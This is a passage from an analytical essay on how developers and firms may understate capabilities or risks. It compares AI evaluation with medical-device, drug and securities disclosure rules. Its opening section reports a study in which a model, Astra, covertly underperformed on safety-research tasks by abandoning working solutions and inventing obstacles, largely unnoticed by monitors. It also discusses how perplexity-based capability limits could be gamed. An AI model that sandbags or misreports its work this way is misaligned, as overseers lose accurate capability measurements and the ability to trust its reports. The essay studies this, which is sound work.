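OpenAI provided some evidence on that question in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when they asked it for help with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only how it framed the work. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items framed as safety research and about 16% of those framed as research into making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

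The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been the right response to many of them. A refusal would also have been much easier to deal with, because the tester would know that the result doesn't measure ability and could mark the item as missing. When a model instead makes a poor attempt without saying so, the tester records a failure and concludes that the model can't do the task. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

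Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model that completed at least 15% of such items. A developer that tested Astra only on work described as safety research would have measured and declared 10%, then released the model without the safeguards. The declared level would have been six points too low, although everyone at the company had told the truth. This wouldn't count as underclaiming, because the developer's evidence was also too low.

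OpenAI measured how well Astra did research, not whether it hid dangerous abilities, so the six-point gap can't be applied to tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. There is some reason to expect a similar problem in those tests, since testing whether a model can help build a weapon is also likely to raise ethical doubts. OpenAI found the gap grew during reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for good results, but didn't find the exact cause. Until someone does, developers can't assume that retraining will remove the gap.

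Neither a law against false statements nor a larger fine for breaking a framework would help with this kind of error. A developer could catch some of these errors by presenting each task in several ways and treating the best result as the model's ability. That would have given 16% in this case, which may still be below what Astra can do.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

Some developers now want shared limits based on a measurement that depends less on judgement. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems' capabilities may exceed people's. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the common measure but didn't say where the first limit should be, who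 would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i. Over N words, the average error, which researchers call the loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one in four, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A lower number means a better predictor, so a developer that wanted to understate its model would report a higher one.

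OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a few days earlier and published the company's own results. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki explaining that the results show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that shared standards are urgent enough to justify publishing them. The published figures are probably reliable on this point, because no company had anything to gain from a high perplexity at the time. Companies will have something to gain from one once a limit depends on the number.

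Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that companies could easily game it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Kaplan thinks that changes to the training method could raise a model's loss without weakening the model, so a company could avoid the limit with almost no downside.

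*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single "zebra" in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score. Any competent auditor would notice this, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler versions exist, and in some cases it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

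A limit on loss can also miss capable models when nobody cheats. Developers measure loss after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 in OpenAI's units. Faisal reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

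Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would instead combine loss with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers.

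Larsen and colleagues still support the perplexity proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They consider it incomplete and open to gaming, but less so than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a definite number. They also expect that auditors would notice the worst abuses and that companies could then improve the standard.

Measuring a model's loss and testing the finished model probably have different weaknesses. A developer can manipulate the loss, but it is measured on the raw model, before the stage of training in which Astra's covert underperformance grew. A finished model's capability is harder for a developer to disguise from a determined tester, but the test is accurate only if the model performs as well as it can.

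## Drug and device labels that decide what must be reported

Makers of drugs and medical devices have had decades to adjust to rules that hold them to their own statements, while AI developers have had little time. American device makers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions since 1984, according to the history in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). Drug companies have long had different deadlines for reporting a reaction, depending on whether the drug's label lists it.

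### Malfunctions under American device law

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device malfunctions when it fails "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and those specifications "include all claims made in the labeling". This definition is the closest precedent for the European Commission's draft guidance on AI. A triage tool that achieves 89% has met its specification if the label promises 85%, so an investigator would have to rely on the words "otherwise perform as intended", which are as open to argument here as in the Commission's draft.

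A maker can't easily narrow a device's intended use by leaving a use off the label. The device's intended performance depends on the use for which the maker labels or markets it. Under US regulations in the eCFR, evidence of that use can include the maker's advertising, the device's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A company that labels its triage tool for adults and then sells it to children's hospitals would struggle to argue that it never meant the tool for children.

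A manufacturer has to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. In its guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the FDA presumes that any malfunction will recur and treats such harm as likely unless the chance is remote. A failure of the device's essential function can also be reportable, and that function includes "any use widely prescribed within the practice of medicine", even if the label doesn't mention it. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the manufacturer must keep reporting further cases until two years pass without another death or serious injury, or until the FDA accepts its evidence that the risk is now remote, if that happens sooner.

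The label matters most for near misses. Suppose a nurse notices that the tool has ranked a heart attack patient as low risk, and treats him in time. Because nobody is hurt, the maker has to report the event only if it was a malfunction. If the label lists 92% and the tool performs at 89% for a quarter, that is a malfunction, and it could clearly kill somebody if it continued. The maker can argue that nothing went wrong if the label lists only 85%, and the FDA may then hear about the problem only after a patient has been injured.

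The FDA notes in *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) that hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. The agency therefore depends mainly on the maker to report near misses.

However, a maker that wants to report fewer malfunctions has an easier option than weakening its label. It can conclude, for a single event and without losing sales, that a recurrence would be unlikely to hurt anyone. The FDA accepts this conclusion from a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, if the maker keeps a record of the reasoning.

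Makers have a more direct reason to claim less when they state how long an implant will last. If a surgeon replaces an implant near the end of its stated life, the maker has nothing to report unless the replacement involves a death or serious injury linked to the device. The American reporting rules don't require makers to state an expected life. European guidance has a similar standard. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), from a group that represents the EU's member states, lists a fault that drains a battery faster than the instructions indicate as an example of a malfunction.

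Suppose an implant's battery lasts ten years on average, with a standard deviation of one year. If the maker states a life of ten years, half of the batteries will run out early. If it states eight years, only about 2% will, but patients will need surgery at the same times either way. The maker's main reason to state ten years is that surgeons will prefer an implant with a longer stated life, because every replacement means another operation.

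### What keeps device makers from claiming too little

A maker must also report any death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, even if the device didn't malfunction. The FDA counts harm from poor design, unclear labelling and mistakes by users, as well as indirect harm from a diagnostic device that gives a wrong result. In the original triage example, where the man suffers permanent damage, the maker would have to report the injury whether it had promised 92% or 85% on the label.

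Listing a danger on the label doesn't exempt the maker from reporting it either. The FDA states in its guidance that events "anticipated or intrinsically caused by a device are not exempt from reporting". But a warning can keep a near miss from counting as a malfunction. The FDA gives the example of a label that warns against using the device with an incompatible component from another company. If someone combines them and the device stops working, the maker has no malfunction to report, but it must still report the event if the combination may have led to a serious injury.

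American device law thus uses a test based on harm for serious injuries and one based partly on the maker's claims for near misses. Makers gain much less from underclaiming than they would if both tests relied on their claims. The drawback is the volume of reports. The FDA receives hundreds of thousands of device reports a year, and a substantial fraction of them are about malfunctions.

In 2018 the FDA began to let makers of many devices report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. It generally excluded device types less than two years old, because it wanted faster and more detailed information about those. Cheaper reporting weakens the incentive to underclaim, because a maker saves less money on each malfunction report it avoids by promising less.

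While planning the summaries, the FDA proposed that makers should still individually report malfunctions that were the subject of a recall. Some commenters objected that this might discourage voluntary recalls. They had an interest in lighter rules, and their prediction isn't evidence that makers would behave this way. But they described the same kind of incentive that is behind underclaiming, where a company avoids a duty by avoiding the act that triggers it.

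Review before sale also limits how little a maker can claim. To sell many medium-risk devices in the United States, a maker must show that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already on sale. If the existing triage tool has a declared accuracy of 92%, a maker that declares 85% for a new one will have to explain the difference. High-risk devices need a fuller review of their own evidence.

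These reviews are better at setting a minimum than at revealing a device's true performance. If the existing tool's declared performance is 85%, the maker of a 92% tool can also declare 85% and still pass the comparison. Reviewers mainly look for claims that go beyond the evidence, and a modest claim is easier to support. Most low-risk devices skip this review. For AI devices, the comparison can also rest on limited evidence, since many had no clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them.

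### Listed and unlisted drug reactions

A drug's label mostly affects how quickly the FDA hears about a reaction. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, as it stood in July 2026, requires companies to report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days. Serious reactions include those that cause death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. An unexpected reaction is one that the drug's current label doesn't list.

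Once the label lists a reaction, the company can leave new cases for its periodic report, which is due quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. The company must still send a record of each case, but the annual report is due 60 days after the anniversary of approval, so the FDA may not learn of a hospital stay at the start of the reporting year until 14 months later.

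The distinction makes sense because the FDA monitors drugs after approval to find rare, delayed or long-term effects that earlier testing missed, and another case of a known reaction usually adds less information than the first case of a new one. The FDA's explanation of a later version of the rules recounts that the agency once proposed a single deadline of 30 working days for almost all reactions, expected or not. Commenters criticised the proposal, and the deadline still depends on the label.

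A company gains little from listing reactions in vague terms, because a reaction that is more severe or more specific than the one on the label still counts as unexpected. For example, a label that mentions hepatitis doesn't cover hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. One that mentions only "cerebral vascular accidents", or strokes, doesn't cover inflammation of the brain's blood vessels. A reaction that the company foresaw from the way the drug works also counts as unexpected if the label doesn't list it.

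A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to be specific. If a model card listed only "inaccurate output" as a risk, a lawyer's report that the model had invented court cases would still fall under the urgent deadline. To avoid that deadline, the developer would have to name the problem in the card, which would also inform users. The developer would be underclaiming only if it listed problems that its evidence didn't support.

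In its 2003 proposal for new safety rules, the FDA also included a category called "always expedited reports" for certain grave reactions, such as acute liver failure, whether or not the label listed them. The agency didn't adopt the category, and the 15-day rule still applies only to unexpected reactions.

### Clinical trials and the list of expected reactions

The same incentive exists before a drug goes on sale. The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the company developing the drug, writes an investigator's brochure that summarizes what is known about the drug for the trial's doctors. In Europe, part of this brochure, the *reference safety information*, lists the serious reactions that the sponsor treats as expected. If the drug may have caused a serious reaction that isn't on the list, the sponsor must report it to regulators within 15 days, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

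A sponsor with a long list of expected reactions would have fewer urgent reports to make, so European regulators' Clinical Trials Facilitation Group issued guidance in 2017 that restricted what sponsors could list. A sponsor generally can't list a serious reaction because similar drugs cause it. Trial patients must already have had the reaction, normally more than once, and the sponsor must have reason to think the drug caused it. If the drug isn't yet on the market, regulators generally treat any fatal reaction as unexpected.

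The sponsor also needs regulators' approval before it can use a longer list, and until then it must keep reporting new cases as unexpected. In the flaw-reporting trial at DEF CON, by contrast, the panel's disclaimer about legal advice took effect at once. Under a rule like the one for clinical trials, bad legal advice would have remained reportable until an outside body approved the change.

### Why drug labels are so long

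Drug labels are long, as we would expect if manufacturers benefit from listing reactions. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, used software to count the reactions on more than 5,600 American drug labels. The average label listed about 70, and the longest list had 525. A doctor checking whether a drug explains a patient's symptom will often find the symptom in a list that long, which makes the list less useful for diagnosis.

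The count doesn't establish why companies listed those reactions or how many belong on the labels, since a drug may really cause 70 different problems. Generic drugs must usually carry the same warnings as the original brand, so thousands of labels may reflect far fewer decisions.

The FDA had tried to shorten the lists in 2006. Its new labelling rule limited the adverse reactions section to events plausibly linked to the drug, and put the most important information in a summary at the top. The rule applied first to new and recently approved drugs, so many of the labels in the 2011 study still had the old format. The study is therefore a poor test of whether the rule worked.

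Fear of lawsuits is the main rival explanation for the long lists. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The label already warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but a jury found that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against the method of injection and awarded her about $7 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the label didn't protect the company. Such lawsuits were common long before this decision, and they give companies a strong reason to add any warning that a future jury might look for.

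No well-known study has separated the effect of the reporting deadline from the effect of lawsuits. The rules suggest that the deadline matters less. Many entries on a typical label are minor complaints such as headache and nausea. Minor reactions never require a 15-day report, so a company gains no time by listing them. Listing a serious reaction only postpones a report the company must send anyway, and that delay is worth far less than avoiding a verdict like Levine's.

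Researchers could look for the deadline's effect by comparing only serious reactions. If the deadline influences companies, they should be quicker to list a serious reaction that generates many urgent reports than one that is equally dangerous and equally well supported by evidence but generates few. Lawsuits would complicate the comparison, because a reaction with many reports also has many potential plaintiffs. The comparison would work better in countries where patients rarely sue drug companies.

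Drug labels are therefore good evidence that companies will admit many limits in a document to protect themselves, but weak evidence that reporting rules cause this. AI developers have similarly mixed motives, so if their model cards grow longer after incident reporting begins, the reason could again be fear of lawsuits.

### Exemptions that require a number

European device law exempts some expected harm from individual reporting, but only if the maker can show that the harm qualifies. Article 87, in the European Union's *Reporting of serious incidents and field safety corrective actions* (2017), requires makers to report serious incidents except for expected side-effects that are "clearly documented in the product information and quantified in the technical documentation". The maker must also watch for trends in those side-effects. According to the MDCG, the side-effects must be acceptable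 when weighed against the device's benefits. If the maker can't show before the reporting deadline that a side-effect was expected, it must report the incident. By comparison, under the Commission's AI draft, a provider that decides an event wasn't a malfunction doesn't have to prove it.

Suppose a maker expects a skin implant to cause a serious rash in some patients. The maker has to report every serious case if it writes only that the implant "may cause skin reactions", but it can report the trend instead if it documents the rash and states a rate of 1%. The exemption gives makers a reason to replace vague warnings with precise ones.

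It does less to make sure that the stated rate is right. Under Article 88, a maker must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of side-effects, compared with what its own documents treat as foreseeable. If the maker stated a 1% rate of rashes, it would expect 20 among 2,000 patients. If the true rate rose to 2%, about 40 patients would have a rash, far more than chance could explain, and the maker would have to report the increase. If the maker had stated 3%, it would have expected 60 rashes, so 40 would not count as an increase.

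Inflating the rate has drawbacks for the maker. A 3% rate of rash must still be acceptable, and doctors may choose an implant with a lower rate. For higher-risk devices, an outside assessor also examines the maker's evidence before the device goes on sale and may ask where the 3% came from.

This guidance defines a side-effect as an unwanted effect on the body from normal use of the device, so the exemption wouldn't cover a triage tool's mistakes. The rules for laboratory tests come closer to covering them. The 2024 revision of the MDCG's guidance, which Casus Consulting (2024) reproduces in part, introduces the "expected erroneous result", a wrong result that falls within the test's stated performance. The maker must document and quantify such errors, show that they are acceptable and report trends in them. It must individually report any error that falls outside the stated performance and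 leads to serious harm. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, highlights that the burden of proof is the same as for side-effects, so a maker that can't show in time that an error was expected must treat it as a serious incident.

The European approach, if applied to AI, would have a weakness that American device law avoids. Suppose a laboratory test misses 8% of infections and its maker says so. When the test wrongly clears a patient who later becomes seriously ill, the maker can argue that the error was one of the expected 8%. If the maker had stated 15%, it could make that argument even after the test had become much worse. Under the American rule, the patient's illness would be reportable at either figure. The European approach discourages vagueness, but it gives makers more to gain from understating a test's performance, because doing so can exempt individual cases of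 serious harm from reporting.

European guidance is also more lenient than US rules toward makers that name few uses. One example of "abnormal use" in the MDCG's guidance is a doctor using a device for a condition outside its instructions, which the maker has to handle only in its internal quality system. In the United States, the maker would have to report a serious injury from the same use.

The UK has consulted on a simpler fix, which would require makers to report serious incidents even when they are expected. The implant maker would then have to report every serious rash, whether or not its documents listed the rash and whatever rate they stated. It would still have reason to list the rash, since doctors need to know about it and an unwarned patient might sue. But regulators would receive many reports of harm they already know about. Great Britain's new rules on monitoring devices after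 sale took effect in June 2025. They are separate from the EU's, so a maker selling in both markets can't assume that the European exemption also applies in Britain.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is that regulators review drug labels. The FDA approves the wording before a drug goes on sale, and its reviewers can see the trial results. A company can strengthen a warning without prior approval only if it has new evidence, and the agency can still reject the change. Nobody outside the company has to approve a model card. Under the AI Act, most providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III check their own compliance, and an authority might not open the technical file until something has gone wrong. If AI regulators copied the drug rule's exemption for listed problems but not the review, developers could write their own exemptions.

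AI also has no dictionary of failures as widely accepted as the medical one that drug companies and regulators use to code reactions. Because drug reactions are coded in standard terms, an official can look up whether "hepatic necrosis" is on a label. An AI developer whose card mentions "occasional factual errors" could claim that this covers an invented court case, and an authority would have no agreed list of terms to check the claim against.

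Drugs also change much less than software. A tablet taken in December has the same active ingredient as one from January, so an authority can pool a year's reports and compare them with one label. A developer may update its model several times in a year and edit the documentation each time. An authority would need to keep every version of the documentation to know what the developer had declared on the day of an incident.

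Finally, people other than the maker can often recognise harm from a drug. A patient with liver failure knows something is wrong, and the patient's doctor can report the case directly to the FDA. But a job applicant whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects may never learn that the software made a mistake, or even that the employer used it. An authority would depend much more on the developer's own records for errors of that kind.

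## Company forecasts and the law of misleading statements

Companies listed on American stock exchanges often publish forecasts of their results, called guidance, and must later report the actual results. Many forecast earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts and gives the quarterly ones a lighter review, so investors learn within months whether a company fell short. A hospital that buys a triage tool seldom gets a comparable figure for the tool's performance. If companies promise less when they expect to suffer for missing a promise, that should be easier to see in earnings guidance than in AI documentation.

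Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023) surveyed 357 managers at listed companies for *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*. Among those whose companies forecast earnings, 70% said that a result below the forecast range would very likely make later forecasts less credible, and 56% said it would very likely cause a significant fall in the share price. Only 10% thought a shareholder lawsuit very likely. Most of the penalty for missing a forecast therefore comes from investors, and the courts add to it.

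### Forecasts that a company can beat

Stock analysts, who work mostly for banks and brokers, publish forecasts too, and managers can influence those forecasts by choosing what to tell the analysts. In the 1990s the business press accused companies of getting analysts to lower their forecasts just before results came out, so that the results would beat them. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, tested the accusation on 53,653 quarterly results from 1984 to 2001.

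In every period, analysts' forecasts started too high and fell as the announcement approached. In the 1980s, the typical final forecast was still a little too high. From 1992, it was about a cent per share below the actual result.

Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts, so they looked for companies with the most to gain from a good surprise. Many companies stop their directors and officers from trading shortly before results, so these insiders tend to sell soon afterwards, when a disappointing result would cost them most. Companies met or beat the last forecast in 66% of the quarters in which insiders were net sellers afterwards, and in 54% of the others.

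To check whether insiders had simply sold because good results had pushed the price up, Richardson and colleagues also examined quarters in which the result was worse than analysts had first forecast. Analysts had cut their forecasts far enough for the company to meet or beat them in 27% of such quarters when insiders then sold, compared with 21% when insiders didn't sell. The difference remained after they adjusted for size, growth, profitability and industries with many lawsuits. This fits private guidance better than luck, although the conversations are inferred.

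Earlier research that Richardson and colleagues rely on suggests that investors reward a company for beating the latest forecast, even if that forecast has fallen far since the start of the quarter. A company can therefore benefit from a high forecast at the start and a low one at the end. Under a rule that compares performance with the current technical file, an AI developer could likewise declare a high performance figure at launch and lower it before a bad quarter.

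In the survey by Call and colleagues, 60% of managers said their private expectation was above the midpoint of their published range, and fewer than 7% said it was below. Their main reason was to leave room for an unexpected downturn. One manager explained that with an internal budget of $3.00 a share, the company would start by forecasting $2.90, raise the forecast each quarter until it reached about $2.97, and then beat it by three cents. The understatement shrinks from 3.3% to 1% over the year. An honest safety margin would also shrink as less time remained for things to go wrong, but this manager called the practice a "game".

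Only about one in ten of the managers contacted took part in the survey. Of those who did, 88% put the chance that earnings would land within their initial range at 70% or more, but their companies' earnings had done so 31% of the time. When earnings missed the range, they were more often above it than below. So managers tend to forecast low, yet still underestimate how much results vary. A developer whose system falls outside its declared range may have made the same mistake without trying to deceive anyone.

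Some companies have a reason to set expectations too high. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) also studied "walk-ups", in which managers guide analysts towards a forecast that the company will miss. A company about to buy back its own shares, for example, would pay less for them after missing a forecast. The direction of the bias seems to depend on what the company plans to do next. An AI developer might likewise claim more before raising money and less before an inspection.

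### Puffery and the safe harbour for forecasts

A company can also make a claim too vague to be proven false. American courts call a statement *puffery* if it is so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and shareholders can't win a fraud case over puffery. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over JPMorgan Chase's dealings with Enron, partly because the bank's statements about its integrity and disciplined risk management were puffery. By the same reasoning, the maker of a triage tool could safely tell investors that the tool "sets the standard in emergency care", but not that it is 92% accurate when tests show 80%.

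Investors limit how far companies can take this. In the survey by Call and colleagues, 83.5% of managers said their company normally gave guidance, and among the main reasons was that investors and analysts wanted it. A hospital that seldom buys a triage system can't press the maker for numbers the way an analyst can press a company every quarter.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a *safe harbour* for company forecasts. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds "meaningful" cautionary statements, which must name important factors that could make the actual result differ from the forecast. It also protects the company if shareholders can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about present facts or forecasts made in an initial public offering,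 and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

Congress didn't want companies to qualify for legal protection with boilerplate, standard warnings copied from one document to the next. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court let shareholders continue their suit against a maker of medical products whose warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. The company's internal documents hadn't yet been disclosed, so the judges couldn't tell whether the warnings covered the most important risks.

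Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies with a greater risk of lawsuits published more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year and made it easier to read. This suggests that not all such warnings are boilerplate. The finding is weaker evidence that lawsuits caused the improvement, because companies that attract lawsuits may also run riskier businesses and have more to warn about. Companies added warnings when their legal risk rose but didn't remove them when it fell. If a list of warnings only grows, readers will eventually struggle to tell which ones matter, as they do with a drug label that lists 70 side effects.

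A 1999 court ruling provides a cleaner test. In the *Silicon Graphics* case, the federal appeals court for California and other western states unexpectedly made it harder for shareholders to sue. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) found that financial reports from companies in those states became significantly easier to read after the ruling, compared with reports from companies elsewhere. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same ruling and also treats the threat of lawsuits as a source of unreadable reports.

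These findings can be consistent with the ones on cautionary language, since lawyers may polish the warnings that a judge will examine and pad out the rest. An unreadable report may still contain plenty of exact figures, but a reader who can't find them will have trouble holding the company to them.

### Silence and half-truths

Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, silence can be safer than vague wording. The leading case is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss it in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had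 declined, and its share price fell 41%.

An SEC regulation requires companies to disclose known trends that are likely to affect their revenue. Moab, an investor, argued that breaking this duty was enough for a fraud claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and half-truths, which are true but leave out something critical. It doesn't forbid "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing and its silence has no special significance.

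Suppose the triage maker is a listed company and knows that its tool does badly with children. If it announces 92% accuracy "across patients of all ages" and leaves out the children's results, investors can argue that it told a half-truth. They have a much weaker case if the maker has said nothing that bears on children. A company worried about such a lawsuit therefore has a reason to avoid the subject altogether.

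Macquarie withheld bad news, which is closer to overclaiming than to underclaiming, but the rule also applies to good news. If the maker had found that its tool works very well with children, it could withhold that finding without breaking part (b), although its executives couldn't lawfully buy shares based on it.

A company can sometimes be liable for staying silent. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue when required facts are missing from a registration statement, the document a company files before selling new shares to the public. The SEC can also punish a company for ignoring its disclosure rules. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk, and a court may have to decide whether that ban covers half-truths and silence.

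Companies do withdraw forecasts when they become unsure of them. When Call and colleagues surveyed managers about the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, 44% said they had retracted guidance. Only 6% had widened their forecast range, which would have told investors more. Most said the pandemic hadn't changed their overall practice, so many of these retractions were probably temporary. Investors could also see that a forecast was missing, because they were used to getting one. A hospital, however, won't notice that a model card lacks an accuracy figure for children if no earlier card had one.

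### Whether lawsuits make companies say less

Studies of legal risk have reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure*, Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) compared forecasts by companies in the United States with those by companies in Canada, where shareholders sued much less often. Canadian managers issued more forecasts, made them more precise and looked further ahead. They also forecast more when profits were rising, whereas American managers were more likely to forecast when quarterly profits were falling. The researchers adjusted for differences between the companies, but they couldn't rule out that other differences between the two markets affected the results.

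Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that lawsuits can encourage disclosure. When bad news comes out suddenly, everyone who recently bought shares can say the company hid it. An early warning reduces the number of buyers who can say this. Skinner found that companies warned investors before about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, but gave advance notice of fewer than 10% of other results. The warnings were mostly in words, while good news tended to come with a number.

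That pattern fits a fear of lawsuits, but managers who want analysts to trust them would also give early warnings, and Skinner didn't compare companies with more and less legal risk. Skinner's later study, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), found that early disclosures were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits than in other quarters, because very bad news makes both a warning and a lawsuit more likely. Anyone who compared only the totals could conclude that warnings cause lawsuits.

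Studying changes in the law avoids much of this problem, because they alter legal risk for healthy and struggling companies alike. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared companies affected by three such changes, including the *Silicon Graphics* ruling, with similar unaffected companies before and after each change. Companies made fewer forecasts when they expected less legal risk and more when they expected greater risk. CFO Dive reports that companies in the western states had been as likely as others to issue at least one forecast a year, but became 6% less likely to do so after the ruling. Three years later they issued an average of 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for companies elsewhere.

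Another ruling had a similar effect. In 2010 the Supreme Court ended the right to sue in American courts for investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges. According to the American Accounting Association, companies with more of their shares traded abroad then cut back further on forecasts.

The Canadian comparison links fewer lawsuits with more forecasts, which seems to contradict these results. The kind of news probably explains most of the difference. Houston and colleagues found their effect mainly in forecasts of bad news, while the extra Canadian forecasts came when profits were rising. If legal risk discourages optimistic forecasts and encourages warnings, the total number of forecasts can rise or fall.

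*Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings, Cedergren and Dube, 2021) found both effects in the same companies. After a lawsuit, managers forecast good news less often and later, but warned of bad news more often and earlier. Many companies that had never issued forecasts began to do so. Shareholders usually sue after a disappointment, which could itself make managers more cautious, so this evidence isolates the effect of litigation less well than the evidence from court rulings.

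An early warning isn't an underclaim if it only lowers expectations to an accurate level. But Billings and colleagues also found that the companies became more likely to beat analysts' forecasts after the lawsuit, which suggests that some of them pushed expectations too low. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*, found a related effect in published accounts, which became less conservative after the *Silicon Graphics* ruling reduced the threat of lawsuits.

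In the survey by Call and colleagues, only 9% of managers who gave guidance were very concerned that it might lead to lawsuits, compared with 47% of those who gave none. The second group had only 59 managers, and they were reporting a fear of lawsuits rather than experience with them. Even so, the companies that worry most about lawsuits may already have stopped forecasting, in which case studies of the remaining forecasts would make legal risk look less important than it is.

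### Correcting for habitual caution

A forecast that is always too low can still be useful. In *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, Hilary and Hsu (2013) imagine two analysts. The first analyst's forecasts are always three cents too low, while the second's are two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the rest. The second has the smaller average error, but investors should prefer the first because they can add three cents to each forecast and get the right answer.

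They learn to add the three cents by comparing many forecasts with many results. Hospitals could do the same with the triage tool that is 92% accurate but whose maker declares 88.7%, if someone published its true accuracy every quarter. With the two-point standard deviation assumed earlier, the average of eight quarters would usually be within about 1.4 points of 92%, so the 3.3-point understatement would be obvious. A single quarter could easily be off by 3.9 points, so a hospital that saw only one good result couldn't tell whether the maker had been cautious or the tool had had a lucky quarter. A software update partway through would make even the eight-quarter record hard to interpret.

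Professional investors don't correct fully either. Veenman and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Do Investors Fully Unravel Persistent Pessimism in Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts?*, used analysts' past pessimism to predict which companies would probably beat their forecasts. Those companies' shares did significantly better around the announcement of results, which wouldn't have happened if investors had already allowed for the pessimism. Investors did worse where it was harder to tell how pessimistic the forecasts were. Hospitals and AI regulators have much shorter records to learn from, or none.

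### Penalties for saying too little

Securities law can also punish understatement, and Texas Gulf Sulphur wasn't the only company sued for it. The manufacturer Basic denied three times that it was in merger talks and then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that merger talks can matter to investors before the two sides have agreed on a price.

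This deterrent is probably weak against slightly cautious forecasts. A forecast that is three cents too low rarely costs a seller enough to justify a lawsuit, and the 1995 safe harbour protects pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones. The deterrent is stronger when a company conceals something large, because sellers can compare the price they received with the price a few weeks later and calculate their loss.

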